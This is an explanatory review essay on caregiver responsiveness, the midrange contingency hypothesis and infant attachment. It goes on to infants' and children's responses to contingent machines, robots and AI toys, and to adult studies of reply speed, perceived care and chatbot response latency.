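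The same pattern appeared when infants interacted with a stranger. The stranger did not share the mother's habits, so something about the infants must have contributed to the pattern. It could have been an expectation learned at home, as in Bigelow's studies, or temperament. In a follow-up at 12 months, the midrange pattern still held for infants with their mothers but not with strangers.

The 2010 study did not look for a midrange, although it is sometimes taken as a second confirmation. Beebe and colleagues assumed that secure pairs had the best values and tested whether the insecure groups differed from them on average. An average can hide a mixture of very high and very low scores. The study also left out the mothers' voices, so it did not retest the behaviour measured in the 2001 study.

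Results also differ across behaviours on which extreme goes with which kind of insecurity. Disorganized attachment went with high vocal coordination in the 2001 study but with low maternal tracking of engagement and touch in the 2010 study. Avoidant attachment went with low vocal coordination in the 2001 study, yet Carol Malatesta and colleagues found in a 1989 study of facial expressions that mothers of infants later classified as avoidant were more contingent than mothers of those later classified as secure. Either high or low scores can support the hypothesis, which makes it easy to confirm, so these inconsistencies weaken it more than they would a hypothesis that predicted one direction.

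Bornstein and Manian make the most general case for moderation. They question the assumption that more of a good parenting practice is always better, and sum up their alternative as "some is more". They found that rated sensitivity rises with contingency and then falls, using spline regression, which fits one line to the data up to a certain point and another beyond it.

Their study is much larger than the others, but it measured a different outcome. Observers rated the mothers, so the falling line shows how very contingent mothers look to observers, not what becomes of their infants. The study also does not identify what share of signals a mother should answer. The turning point is where responses become distinguishable from chance, which depends on the amount of behaviour analysed as well as the strength of the contingency. In a longer film, or with a more active infant, a weaker contingency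 would be distinguishable from chance.

### Why might very close tracking be a bad sign?

Jaffe's team proposed that high coordination reflects vigilance. People watch each other closely when a situation is new, difficult or threatening, because this makes the other person easier to predict. On this view, tight coordination is a sign of strain, while a moderate level leaves both partners room to take the initiative. The psychologist Dale Hay has suggested that tight coordination harms infants more directly, because an infant who has to pay too much attention to a partner has less left for everything else.

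The evidence that anxious or needy mothers track their infants too closely is mixed. In earlier work by Beebe's group, mothers who scored high on emotional dependency did follow their infants' gaze more closely. Depressed mothers followed gaze less closely, although their facial and vocal coordination was higher. Müller, Zietlow and colleagues (2022), in *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels*, cite a study in which anxious mothers were less contingent than other mothers, the opposite of what the vigilance account predicts.

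In the 2010 study, mothers of resistant infants shifted less predictably between sitting back and leaning in, and the infants watched their mothers' faces vigilantly. This fits the usual description of resistant attachment, in which the caregiver responds inconsistently and the infant works hard to keep her attention.

Ildiko Koos and György Gergely have a related theory that disorganized attachment may develop when a caregiver alternates between being highly responsive and suddenly unresponsive. In their experiment, six-month-olds who later proved disorganized spent more time than secure infants testing their own movements in a mirror. Koos and Gergely took this as a return to the early preference for perfect contingency. Beebe and colleagues point out that the experiment did not measure whether the mothers' responsiveness alternated this way in everyday play.

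### Mismatch and repair

Tronick, who introduced the still-face procedure, studied what happens during mismatches, when a mother and infant are in different states. For example, the mother may be trying to start a game while the infant is looking away to rest. Tronick estimated that ordinary pairs are in matching states only about 30% of the time. In their review of the field, *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance*, Provenzi, Scotto di Minico and colleagues (2018) write that perfect synchrony might be neither desirable nor possible.

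In Tronick's model, each mismatch between mother and infant is a small stress. The mismatch is repaired when the mother provides what the infant needs or the infant adjusts to what the mother is doing. Over thousands of repairs, the infant learns that mismatches are temporary and practises ways of repairing them. Without mismatches, the infant would get no such practice.

Müller and colleagues link this model to the midrange hypothesis by treating moderate contingency as frequent mismatches with quick repairs, and high contingency as few mismatches. The link is plausible, but a mismatch differs from a missing response. If a mother responds at once to a tired infant with a livelier game, her response is contingent but mismatched. A mother and infant who both smile at the same dog are matched, even though neither is responding to the other. Provenzi and colleagues accordingly place contingency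 and repair in separate cycles of interaction. Their table of studies lists 20 on contingency and only four on repair.

Müller and colleagues tested whether repair predicts attachment. They observed 58 German mothers, 22 of whom had an anxiety disorder, with their infants in the still-face procedure when the infants were three to eight months old. They timed how long each pair took to reach a positive match once the mother started playing again. In a match, the mother smiled or spoke warmly while the infant smiled or at least watched her. Pairs took 8.9 seconds on average, and nine pairs did not reach a match within the two minutes allowed. In the Strange Situation at 12 to 24 months, 37 infants were secure and 21 insecure.

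Each extra second before the first match raised the odds of insecure attachment by 4.2%, which compounds to about 50% for a ten-second delay. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.5% to 11% per second. This analysis left out the nine pairs that never matched, because they had no first-match time. In a second analysis that included them, pairs whose infants later proved insecure were about half as likely as the others to reach their first match at any given moment.

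A mother's anxiety disorder had a larger effect, multiplying the odds of insecurity by 5.4. Müller and colleagues describe this as a more than fivefold increase in risk, but odds and risk differ. For a pair that matched immediately, their model implies a 14% chance of insecurity if the mother had no disorder and 47% if she had one, a little over three times the risk.

The link between slow repair and insecurity supports half of Tronick's idea. But Müller and colleagues fitted a model in which faster repair always means lower risk, with the lowest risk for pairs that matched at once, so it could not have detected harm from too few mismatches. The researchers also created the break by asking the mothers to go still, so the study did not measure how the pairs dealt with the ordinary mismatches of play.

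### How can more sensitivity still be better?

A much larger body of research on sensitivity weighs against the idea that less responsiveness can be better. In 1997 Marianne De Wolff and Marinus van IJzendoorn combined more than 60 studies of infants and found that sensitive mothers were more likely to have securely attached infants, with a correlation of 0.24. Sheri Madigan and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 2024 meta-analysis that covered fathers as well as mothers.

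O'Neill, Badovinac and colleagues (2021) extended the finding to older children in *The longitudinal and concurrent relationship between caregiver sensitivity and preschool attachment*, which reviewed 36 studies of 21 samples, with 3,847 participants in all. When researchers had rated sensitivity on a single scale, caregivers of secure or organized children scored about half a standard deviation (0.46 to 0.59) higher than caregivers of insecure or disorganized ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one secure and one insecure child, the secure child's caregiver would have the higher rating about 64% of the time. Differences in sensitivity still leave most of the variation in attachment unexplained.

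O'Neill and colleagues expected measures that combined sensitivity with other qualities, such as warmth, to predict attachment better than sensitivity alone. The combined measures did no better, with differences of 0.34 to 0.49, though warmth may still matter to children.

Security can rise steadily with sensitivity and still be highest at moderate contingency, because a caregiver can be highly contingent and insensitive at once. In chase and dodge, for example, a mother moves in every time her infant turns away. She is responding promptly and reliably to a signal, but she has misread it. If she let the infant rest, she would be counted as responding less but rated as more sensitive. The two findings are also compatible if few parents respond too much. Most parents would then lie on the rising part of the curve, so a large sample would show a mostly upward trend.

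This shows that both findings can be true, but not that the midrange hypothesis is true. Bornstein and Manian link contingency to sensitivity, and the meta-analyses link sensitivity to attachment, but neither link is strong enough to guarantee one between contingency and attachment. The case for sensitivity also has some experimental support. O'Neill and colleagues cite reviews in which programmes for parents, mostly designed to increase sensitivity, were associated with less disorganized attachment. None of the midrange studies trained parents to respond less and then followed the children, so a difficult infant could cause both the close tracking and the insecurity.

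### Does any of this apply to machines?

Even if the midrange hypothesis is right for parents, applying it to AI companions is guesswork. Under the hypothesis, very high contingency goes with insecurity, and a critic could argue that companions are more contingent than any parent. But "high" in these studies means high for a human being. Ordinary mothers leave many signals unanswered, while a companion answers every message, which is far outside the range of the data.

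The two kinds of contingency are also on different scales. Jaffe and Beebe measured whether one person's rhythm or expression shifts with the other's from moment to moment. A chatbot that exchanges written messages has no face or continuous rhythm, so always replying does not place it at the high end of their measure. If it met good news, bad news and bad ideas with the same encouragement, it would resemble the mother with the unchanging smile, who has a perfect sufficiency index but almost no tracking. The nearest finding in the infant research would then be the one about mothers who smiled at distressed infants, where the problem was the kind of response and not its reliability.

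The vigilance account gives another reason for doubt. If close tracking predicts insecurity because anxious parents track closely, the anxiety itself may be harmful, for example through rough handling or a tense face. A chatbot replies just as often whether or not anything is wrong, so the frequency of its replies is not a sign of anxiety. And if infants become vigilant because their caregivers are unpredictable, a partner that always answers should give its user less reason to be vigilant, at least about whether an answer will come. Koos and Gergely's theory would be a reason to study interruptions instead, such as an outage or a sudden change in how a familiar companion behaves.

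Tronick's model applies more easily to chatbots, because it concerns what a person gets to practise. Chatbots create mismatches when they misread a question or strike the wrong tone, and the user objects. The repair is usually quick, since the chatbot apologizes and tries again in its next message, and quick repair is good by the measure Müller and colleagues used. But in Tronick's account, an infant sometimes repairs a mismatch by adjusting to the mother, who is tired or busy or wants to play something else. A chatbot has no such needs, so it does nearly all the adjusting. Müller and colleagues timed how soon pairs repaired a mismatch but did not record which partner adjusted, so their results cannot show whether practice in adjusting to someone else matters.

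## Machines as partners for infants and children

By seven months, an infant has had thousands of exchanges with people but, in most homes, none with a machine that answers her babbling. Researchers can therefore introduce such a machine and test whether she comes to expect it to answer. Evidence on whether the experience changes what she expects of people is much harder to find.

### A car that answers babbling

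Julia Venditti, Michael Goldstein and colleagues at Cornell University used a remote-controlled car in *Contingency Enables the Formation of Social Expectations About an Artificial Agent* (2024). *Timely responses—even from a car—drive babies' learning* (Dean, 2024) describes the procedure. More than 60 infants aged seven and eight months, accompanied by their caregivers, each met either the car or an unfamiliar adult in a large playroom. In the contingent groups, the partner responded to the infant's babbling as often as the infant's caregiver would. The car rolled forward and played a vowel sound, while the adult made a similar sound, touched the infant's shoulder and smiled. In the yoked groups, the car or adult responded on a schedule unrelated to the babbling. After ten minutes, the partner stopped responding for two minutes.

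Infants in every group became more vocal when the partner stopped, and the increase was largest in the group with the contingent car. Psychologists call this an extinction burst, a brief surge in a behaviour that has just stopped working. Infants in the contingent car group grabbed the car, moved it and babbled at it. They also directed most of their attention to it, while infants in the other groups looked more to their caregivers.

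Part of the increase must have come from the sudden quiet, since infants whose car had moved at random also became more vocal. The extra increase among infants whose car had responded to their babbling is the evidence that they had connected its movements with the sounds they made. Dean reports that they made this connection within ten minutes. Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026) give the exposure as 20 minutes in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, perhaps because they count an earlier phase in which the partner already responded some of the time.

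Oddly, the car provoked a stronger reaction than the contingent adult did. This may be because infants have often seen adults turn their attention elsewhere, but this car had never stopped responding to them. Another possible reason is that infants can grab and push a toy car more freely than a stranger.

The car was far from perfectly contingent because it copied the caregiver's response rate, which earlier work in Goldstein's laboratory put at 50 to 60% of babbling on average. At 55%, any three babbles in a row would go unanswered about 9% of the time (0.45³) even when the car was working normally, so an infant needed several failures to tell that something had changed. If the car had answered every babble, one failure would have been enough. Older research on conditioning also found that a behaviour usually dies out sooner after constant rewards than after occasional ones. An always-responsive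 car might therefore provoke a quicker burst of babbling when it stopped answering, and a quicker loss of interest, but the Cornell team did not try one. The team also gave its car an advantage by matching the response level each infant was used to, which Bigelow found infants respond to best.

Diprossimo and colleagues came closer to constant responding with a plush monkey that repeats whatever it hears and moves its head. An experimenter showed 30 infants of five and six months how the toy worked, hid behind a curtain for three minutes while the infant vocalized to it, and then switched it off. The monkey responded to 74% of the infants' sounds within three seconds; it probably didn't pick up the quiet ones. Vocalizing rose by about 5% with every 15 seconds of play. After the toy was switched off, there was no reliable burst of vocalizing, and the average rate hardly changed, from 4.9 sounds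 a minute to 4.8.

The monkey experiment is weaker evidence of learning than the car experiment. It had no yoked group, so the infants might have grown more vocal with any lively toy, and the rise was no longer significant once the researchers left out the first 15 seconds. They also excluded 24 other infants who became too upset to finish. The burst may have been missing because three minutes was too short to build a firm expectation, or because the infants didn't care enough about the monkey to want it back.

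### Is it a social expectation?

Infants also learn to expect responses from objects that are not social partners. In *Did I just do that?*, infants of six and a half months made coloured shapes appear on a tablet by vocalizing. The shapes appeared almost at once, lasted as long as the sound and grew with its loudness, and the infants learned the connection within five minutes. According to *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, three-month-olds in Tajikistan learned that kicking moved a mobile, even though they spent most of their days in cradles that bind the limbs. They became frustrated when kicking no longer moved it. Babbling at a stalled car may be much the same behaviour as kicking at a stalled mobile.

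Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, wrote a computer model that treats the two situations alike. The simulated infant chooses its next action a according to

probability of a ∝ C + αS

where C measures how much the outcomes that follow the action differ from outcomes in general, S measures how surprising the latest outcome was, and α sets the weight of surprise. While the car responds, C grows and the infant babbles more. When the car stops, S jumps and the infant babbles more still. The model reproduced both increases in the Cornell data without representing a partner at all. This is a modest success, because Xu and Triesch compared the model with only two phases of the experiment, scaled its output to match the data and did not simulate the yoked groups. But it shows that a burst of babbling does not require the infant to think of the car as someone.

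Goldstein concludes from the car experiment that "what's built into the baby is to pay attention to timing", and that infants learn the rest from whoever or whatever responds to them. Some psychologists hold instead that infants start with built-in knowledge of people, such as an ability to recognize faces. The experiment can't settle the question, because seven-month-olds have long experience of babbling at people and getting answers. They may have expected the car to respond as people do, and needed only ten minutes to confirm it. Goldstein also thinks the experiment would probably fail with two-year-olds, so any openness infants have to mechanical partners may fade as they learn to talk.

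### Do children learn from a partner because it responds?

Contingent responses can change what infants do as well as what they expect. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment by Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade in which mothers answered their nine-month-olds' babbling with either a full vowel or a word that alternated consonants and vowels. When the mothers answered at the right moment, infants who heard full vowels produced more full vowels, and those who heard consonant-vowel words produced more consonant-vowel syllables. Infants who heard recordings of their mothers' responses out of step with their babbling did not pick up the patterns.

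As infants' babbling becomes more speech-like, it draws more responses from adults, so the change can sustain itself. Diprossimo and colleagues cite a programme that trained parents to respond more contingently from when their children were six months old. It increased conversational turns and improved the children's vocabulary at 18 months. This is evidence that more responsiveness helps within the human range, where parents start well below 100%, but it gives no reason to think that the gains continue up to 100%.

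Video calls allow a similar test with toddlers, because the same face on the same screen can be live or recorded. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff ran the best-known version in 2014 with children of 24 to 30 months. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* explains that an experimenter taught each child four invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning action, in person, over a video call or in a recording. The recording, a yoked control, showed her talking to a different child over video. The children then saw two actions side by side and heard a question such as "Where is meeping?" Only those taught in person or over the live call learned the verbs.

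The recording was less relevant to the children as well as badly timed. In the live conditions, the experimenter first called the child by name and played with them, while children in the recorded condition watched her do this with somebody else. Toddlers have good reason to think a speaker's words concern what is in front of them when they see the speaker reacting to them, but not when a recording is addressed to another child.

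In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) had a speaker teach a new word to 176 toddlers aged 24 or 30 months. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and either responded to the child or followed a script. The researchers concluded that a responsive speaker on a screen was not enough to support word learning. The speaker used social cues to show what the word meant, and toddlers may find it hard to connect a person on a screen with things in their own room.

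By preschool age, children may follow a story just as well with a partner who only appears to respond to them. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* compared a live reader, a reader on a video call and a recorded reader who only seemed to interact, and found no difference in how much children benefited. Television characters have long used this technique, asking a question, pausing, and carrying on as though they had heard the child. What the partner talks about still matters. In work summarized in *Socializing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, talking about maths with a familiar virtual character improved children's maths, but small talk with it did not.

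### What infants make of robots

Robots can combine a body with contingent behaviour. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of children between 2 and 35 months and found that children often understood a robot better when it behaved interactively. Infants who saw a robot respond contingently to a person were more likely to treat it as a social being. Two-year-olds kept a conversation going longer when a toy robot stayed on their topic than when it changed the subject. The robot replied in both cases, so by this age a well-timed reply engages a child less if it ignores what she said.

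Beier and Carey found that infants who watched something respond contingently to another person treated it as an agent only when the exchange could pass for a social one. Beier and Carey think that infants judge exchanges they only watch by a different process from those they take part in, so the infants who babbled at the Cornell car may have needed less evidence to treat it as an agent.

Several of the studies that Flatebø and colleagues reviewed also found that infants distinguish robots from people. Twelve-month-olds followed a robot's gaze but, unlike with a human, did not expect to find an object where it was looking. Toddlers copied what robots did with objects, but they copied people more often. Infants aged 6 to 14 months could distinguish a human from a mechanical-looking robot but not from a very lifelike android, which suggests that appearance can matter as much as behaviour.

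These findings mostly come from single laboratory sessions. Most of the robots performed preset actions, few studies included a human or another machine for comparison, and only one study followed children's interactions with a robot over a long period. *Multimodal Dialogue Management for Multiparty Interaction with Infants* (2018) describes a more responsive system, an on-screen character that used sign language with babies. Three of the four babies in the study had never been exposed to sign language, yet they tried to copy the character's signs. Because the study had only four babies and no control group, it shows only that such a system can hold an infant's interest.

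### Do children carry a machine's habits over to people?

Like Bigelow, Goldstein's laboratory found signs that infants carry expectations from caregivers to strangers, according to Newswise's *babies learn power of voice through experimentation*. The car experiment could not show whether infants also carry expectations from a machine to a person, because each infant met either the car or the adult, not both.

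Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested for transfer in 22 older children, aged five to ten. Each child chatted with an animated character on a tablet, while a hidden researcher controlled what it said. The character told the child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. It then slowed from 90% of the device's normal speaking rate to 20%, and returned to 90% whenever the child said the word. All the children learned to do this, 14 of them without a reminder.

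The children then talked with a second character, with a parent, and with a researcher they had just met. All three also slowed down at times. Nobody mentioned the word again. Parents later repeated the test at home and reported the results.

| Partner who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 | 68% |
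| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 | 18% |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 | 55% |

Because the word was nonsense, the children must have learned it from the machine, and in that sense the study clearly shows transfer. About half the children continued to use the word at home. But they used it differently with different partners. With the characters, they said it flatly and went on with the conversation. With parents, 11 of the 13 who used it said it playfully, laughing or grinning, and several parents called it an inside joke. Six children remarked that the parent was behaving like a machine, including one who asked, "Why are you acting like part of the robots?"

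The joke works only if the child knows that mothers do not normally speed up on command. So most of the children had learned a new phrase without changing how they expected parents to behave. Their patience with the researcher also supports this. Most of them had just spent time with machines that obeyed a one-word order, yet 18 of 22 sat through the researcher's painfully slow questions without trying that order. Some stared or suppressed a laugh, which suggests that they had noticed the slowness.

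The contrast between parent and researcher is harder to interpret than the percentages suggest. The researcher always came last and was conducting an interview, a situation in which children tend to be polite. One of the questions she asked slowly was whether people and robots should be treated the same way, which could have reminded a child to treat them differently. The study also had no comparison group of children who had never met the characters, so it can't show whether the experience made anyone slightly less patient.

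The University of Washington (2021) went beyond the evidence when it publicized the study as a sign that parents might not need to worry about voice assistants making children bossier. Hiniker and colleagues taught children one odd word in a single visit of about 46 minutes, and they note that children might treat a habit differently if they absorbed it gradually or also heard it from people. Expecting a quick answer is that kind of habit, and it involves no odd word that a child could notice and laugh at as a robot word.

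### AI toys

Generative AI lets a toy hold an open-ended conversation, which neither the Cornell car nor the plush monkey could do. *ELLA* (2026) reports on such a robot, which tells stories and teaches words to young children at home. Parents described children trying out the robot's words in new situations, and one boy asked his father more questions after a story about a giraffe. Children needed a parent's prompting to use words that rarely come up at home. They were also curious about the robot itself. One wanted to make clothes for it, and another looked inside and said "it has a computer inside".

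Here too the machine influenced family life, but by adding vocabulary and curiosity. Parents' accounts of new words don't show whether a child has become less willing to wait for an answer. The need for prompting suggests that such a robot works best alongside an attentive adult, and families who get this result may not be typical of those who hand a child a talking toy to keep her busy.

The most direct warning about infants comes from Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2025), in *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. It appeared after OpenAI announced a deal with the toymaker Mattel and xAI announced Baby Grok, a chatbot for children. Hirsh-Pasek also worked on the video-call experiment, which helped show that children can learn from a partner on a screen who responds to them. Roche and colleagues argue that babies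 need both predictability and variability. Dealing with a doting parent who adapts to her and an older sibling who won't prepares a child for other people. An AI partner never tires or loses patience. They ask whether a child used to one would choose to leave it for a real friend, and whether she would be ready for the unpredictable two-year-olds at daycare.

Roche and colleagues argue from research on human care. They present no data on infants who use AI partners, and say plainly that the effects are unknown. Their evidence that variability helps is suggestive at best, since the studies linking moderate contingency to secure attachment are correlational and involve only people. They also describe the new toys' timing as mechanical or perfect, which real devices may not achieve. The plush monkey, for example, missed a quarter of what infants said to it. Their point about patience is stronger,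 because a toy does not get tired of a child even if it keeps mishearing her.

They also suggest that babies might not be able to tell a good imitation from a person. The findings on lifelike androids support that worry, while the findings on mechanical robots and robot gaze count against it, at least for toys that look like toys. Even a baby who was fooled would get plenty of variability from her family if she played with the toy for only twenty minutes a day. The danger they describe depends heavily on how much time with people the toy replaces. So does their comparison with Romanian orphanages, where the children had no responsive adults at all.

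Researchers could test part of the argument by using the Cornell car in place of the trained adults in the experiment suggested by Bigelow's findings. Infants would play with a car that responds to either all or half of their babbles, then meet a stranger who responds to half. A single session would be a poor substitute for months with a toy at home, but it would be a first test of whether infants carry their expectations of a machine over to a person.

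## Experiments with adults on reply speed and feeling understood

In conversation, adults usually start speaking about a fifth of a second after the other person stops. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and ranged from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites newer work on 24 languages that found an average of only 59 milliseconds between turns. Some communities leave longer gaps. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that about half the silences in recordings of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, lasted longer than 0.9 seconds.

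A person needs more than 600 milliseconds to find a word and prepare to say it. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* explains that people leave much shorter gaps between turns by planning their reply while the other person is still talking. A quick reply is therefore a sign that someone has been following closely enough to predict how the sentence would continue.

### Fast replies and the feeling of connection

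Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*, tested whether faster replies go with a feeling of "clicking". They recorded 322 ten-minute conversations among 66 students at Dartmouth College, most of whom had never met. The students then watched recordings of their own conversations and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment.

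Students felt more connected in conversations with shorter gaps between turns. When the average gap was one standard deviation longer, connection was 0.28 standard deviations lower and enjoyment was 0.35 lower. Partners of students who generally answered quickly also felt more connected. The moment-to-moment link between gap length and connection was much weaker, at 0.03 standard deviations between strangers and 0.07 in 65 further conversations between close friends.

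The partner's speed predicted a student's sense of connection better than the student's own speed did, which fits the idea that a quick reply makes people feel heard. But these results are correlational, and two people who are getting on well may reply faster because they find each other easier to predict. Templeton and colleagues suspect that speed and connection each increase the other.

To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers edited the gaps in six short clips from the recordings. The original gaps averaged 279 milliseconds. One version cut them to a fifth of their length and another doubled them. The 450 online participants each heard all six clips, with the version of each clip chosen at random. Participants judged the speakers in the faster versions to be more connected and to be enjoying themselves more. In the slower versions, they judged the speakers to be enjoying themselves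 less than in the originals, but not to be reliably less connected.

Since only the gaps between replies differed, timing must have caused the difference in ratings of connection. But the raters were listening to other people's conversations. Nobody altered the gaps in a live conversation and asked the speakers how they felt, so the causal evidence covers only how connected speakers seem to outside listeners.

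Templeton and colleagues call response speed an honest signal because people cannot consciously control differences of a few hundred milliseconds. A voice model's speed depends on software and hardware, and its developers can control differences that small. OpenAI's figure of 0.32 seconds for GPT-4o is close to the average gap in the unedited clips, so by this cue the model would sound like an attentive person.

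### Silences between strangers and friends

Long gaps can occur in conversations that are going well. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, looked at gaps of more than two seconds in 261 conversations between strangers and 65 between friends. Friends had more long gaps. Strangers felt less connected as they entered a long gap, while friends felt more connected. The changes were small, about half a point on a 100-point scale from one reading to the next.

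Three research assistants who did not know which pairs were friends then rated 100 clips. They found the strangers' gaps more awkward, especially the longest ones. Friends were more likely to laugh during a gap, and strangers were more likely to change the subject after it.

This study is correlational too, and friends differ from strangers in many ways besides how they handle silence. People can also respond to each other during a gap in speech, for example by laughing together for three seconds.

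Observers can detect some of this silent responding. Guha, Arias Sarah and Aucouturier (2025), in *The social transfer function*, took clips from video speed dates in which one person talked and the other only listened. In half the clips, they replaced the real listener with someone filmed in a different conversation, much as infant researchers replace a live mother with a recording. The 18 observers in the first experiment told real pairs from false ones slightly better than chance (50%), with a score equivalent to about 60% correct for an unbiased observer. The timing of the listener's mouth and eye movements predicted the observers' judgements better than the amount of movement did.

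A human listener may respond several times before the speaker has finished a sentence, but a chatbot does not respond while its user is typing.

### Waiting for a written reply

People can take hours to answer an email or a text, so a slow reply is harder to interpret than a pause in speech. In eight experiments published in 2021, Laura Giurge and Vanessa Bohns found that people who received non-urgent work emails overestimated how quickly the senders wanted an answer. Some of the pressure to reply at once therefore comes from recipients misjudging what senders expect.

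Reply times nevertheless affect impressions. *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Yoram Kalman and Sheizaf Rafaeli showing that how long someone takes to answer an email affects how the other person evaluates them. The largest body of data comes from hiring on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, where Einav Hart and colleagues analysed transactions for *Speed Is a Signal* (2026). UC San Diego's *Looking for work?* reports that a freelancer who took an hour to answer a request was 46% less likely to get the job, and one who took a day was about 90% less likely.

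These marketplace figures probably overstate how much the impression made by a slow reply affects hiring, because the client may have hired someone else before a late reply arrives, and freelancers who answer promptly may be better organized in general. Experiments with more than 8,600 participants avoid both problems by controlling the reply time. George Mason University's *Why quick responders have the edge on the job hunt* (2026) reports that participants still preferred people who replied quickly, largely because they expected those people to be responsive once hired.

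A slow text from a friend may do less damage than a slow reply to a client deciding whom to hire, because friends have years of other evidence about each other and the client has little. This is an extrapolation from spoken conversation, where a silence does less damage between friends. Studies of texting in close relationships are mostly correlational. In a 2021 survey by Susan Holtzman and colleagues, people in long-distance relationships were more satisfied if they and their partners texted often and responsively, but there was no such link for couples who lived near each other. Texts may matter more when a couple has few other ways to show attention, though happier couples may simply text more.

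### What a reply reveals about care

Harry Reis, Margaret Clark and John Holmes proposed in 2004 that closeness depends on perceived partner responsiveness, the sense of being understood, valued and cared for. That sense depends partly on why the partner seems to have responded. A reply is better evidence of care if the partner was free not to send it.

Suppose Maya texts a busy friend and is unsure whether he cares much about her. She puts the chance at 50%. If he cares, he answers within five minutes 60% of the time, and if he doesn't, 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a prompt reply should raise her estimate to

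0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 75%.

A chatbot replies promptly to everyone, so both probabilities are 1 and the estimate stays at 50%. The reply may still be useful or comforting, but Maya can't infer anything about care from its speed.

The friend's prompt reply is informative because he would be less likely to reply promptly if he were indifferent, not because he is unreliable. If he always replied promptly when he cared, and only 20% of the time otherwise, a prompt reply would raise her estimate that he cares from 50% to 83%.

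The hiring research supports this reasoning. *Too Slow to Hire* (2025), an abstract Hart presented to the Association for Psychological Science, reports that fast replies brought no benefit when people thought they were automatic. The abstract's explanation is that automatic replies do not signal responsiveness.

People also seem to value the content of a reply less when they think a machine wrote it. In a 2024 study, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separately varied who wrote a supportive message and who recipients were told wrote it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when a message was labeled as coming from AI.

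Matan Rubin and colleagues found a similar penalty in 2025 across nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the messages, but participants rated those labelled as human more empathic and supportive. The difference persisted when the researchers varied how long replies took. It came mainly from messages that emphasized shared feeling and care, where beliefs about the sender's motives should matter most.

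These experiments do not isolate the effect of believing that someone chose to respond. An AI label may also make people think that the sender has no feelings or has never been through anything similar, or people may dislike AI. The comparison involves a few messages at most, so it does not show how people feel after weeks with an affirming chatbot.

Rapport may depend less on beliefs about choice than this argument implies. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with a human or with a machine that performed equally well. People credited the machines with much less capacity for intentional action, liked them less and treated them less generously. Yet on average they rated rapport, empathy and similar qualities about the same for both, and disclosed as much about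 themselves. Results for rapport varied widely between studies, and the meta-analysis covers research published from 2003 to 2024, so many of the machines were far less capable than current chatbots.

### Slowing a chatbot down

If people judge chatbots by the standards of human conversation, a short delay should make a chatbot seem more human. Some experiments have found that it does, and others have found that delays make a chatbot less likeable. Lufthansa slowed its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that its instant answers felt unnatural.

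Gnewuch and colleagues suspected that the disagreement reflected what people were used to. They had 202 students ask a chatbot for advice on a mobile phone plan. The chatbot was randomly set to answer either in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds or after an average of 2.3 seconds. Students then rated its social presence, meaning how much it gave a sense of warm, human contact, from 1 to 7.

| Students | Instant replies | Delayed replies |
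|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used a chatbot | 4.25 | 3.74 |

The delay raised social presence for novices and lowered it for experienced users. The second effect is less certain, because its confidence interval runs from just below zero to a full-point drop. The delay made almost no difference to the students' overall intention to use the chatbot again.

Students with and without chatbot experience differed only when the chatbot answered instantly. People may learn from using chatbots to treat instant replies as normal for a machine. But the researchers did not assign students to use chatbots beforehand, and those who had done so may have liked them more from the start. The study also predates ChatGPT, so its experienced students had mostly used much simpler chatbots.

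Longer waits can make a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 and 6.11 for the longer waits. Among the 140 who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. The delay did not change how many prompts people sent, but they had agreed to finish the tasks and could not go elsewhere.

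Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, studied ordinary use of compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers did not win detectably more votes. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question.

The way an answer appeared on the screen affected the votes much more. The site sometimes replayed a stored answer all at once instead of showing a new one as the model generated it. Chen and colleagues compared 265 answers that visitors saw both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded on the screen and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often. They may have thought that less work had gone into it or found a sudden block of text harder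 to read. People therefore do draw conclusions about the quality of a machine's answer from its timing, but none of these measures covered whether they thought the machine cared.

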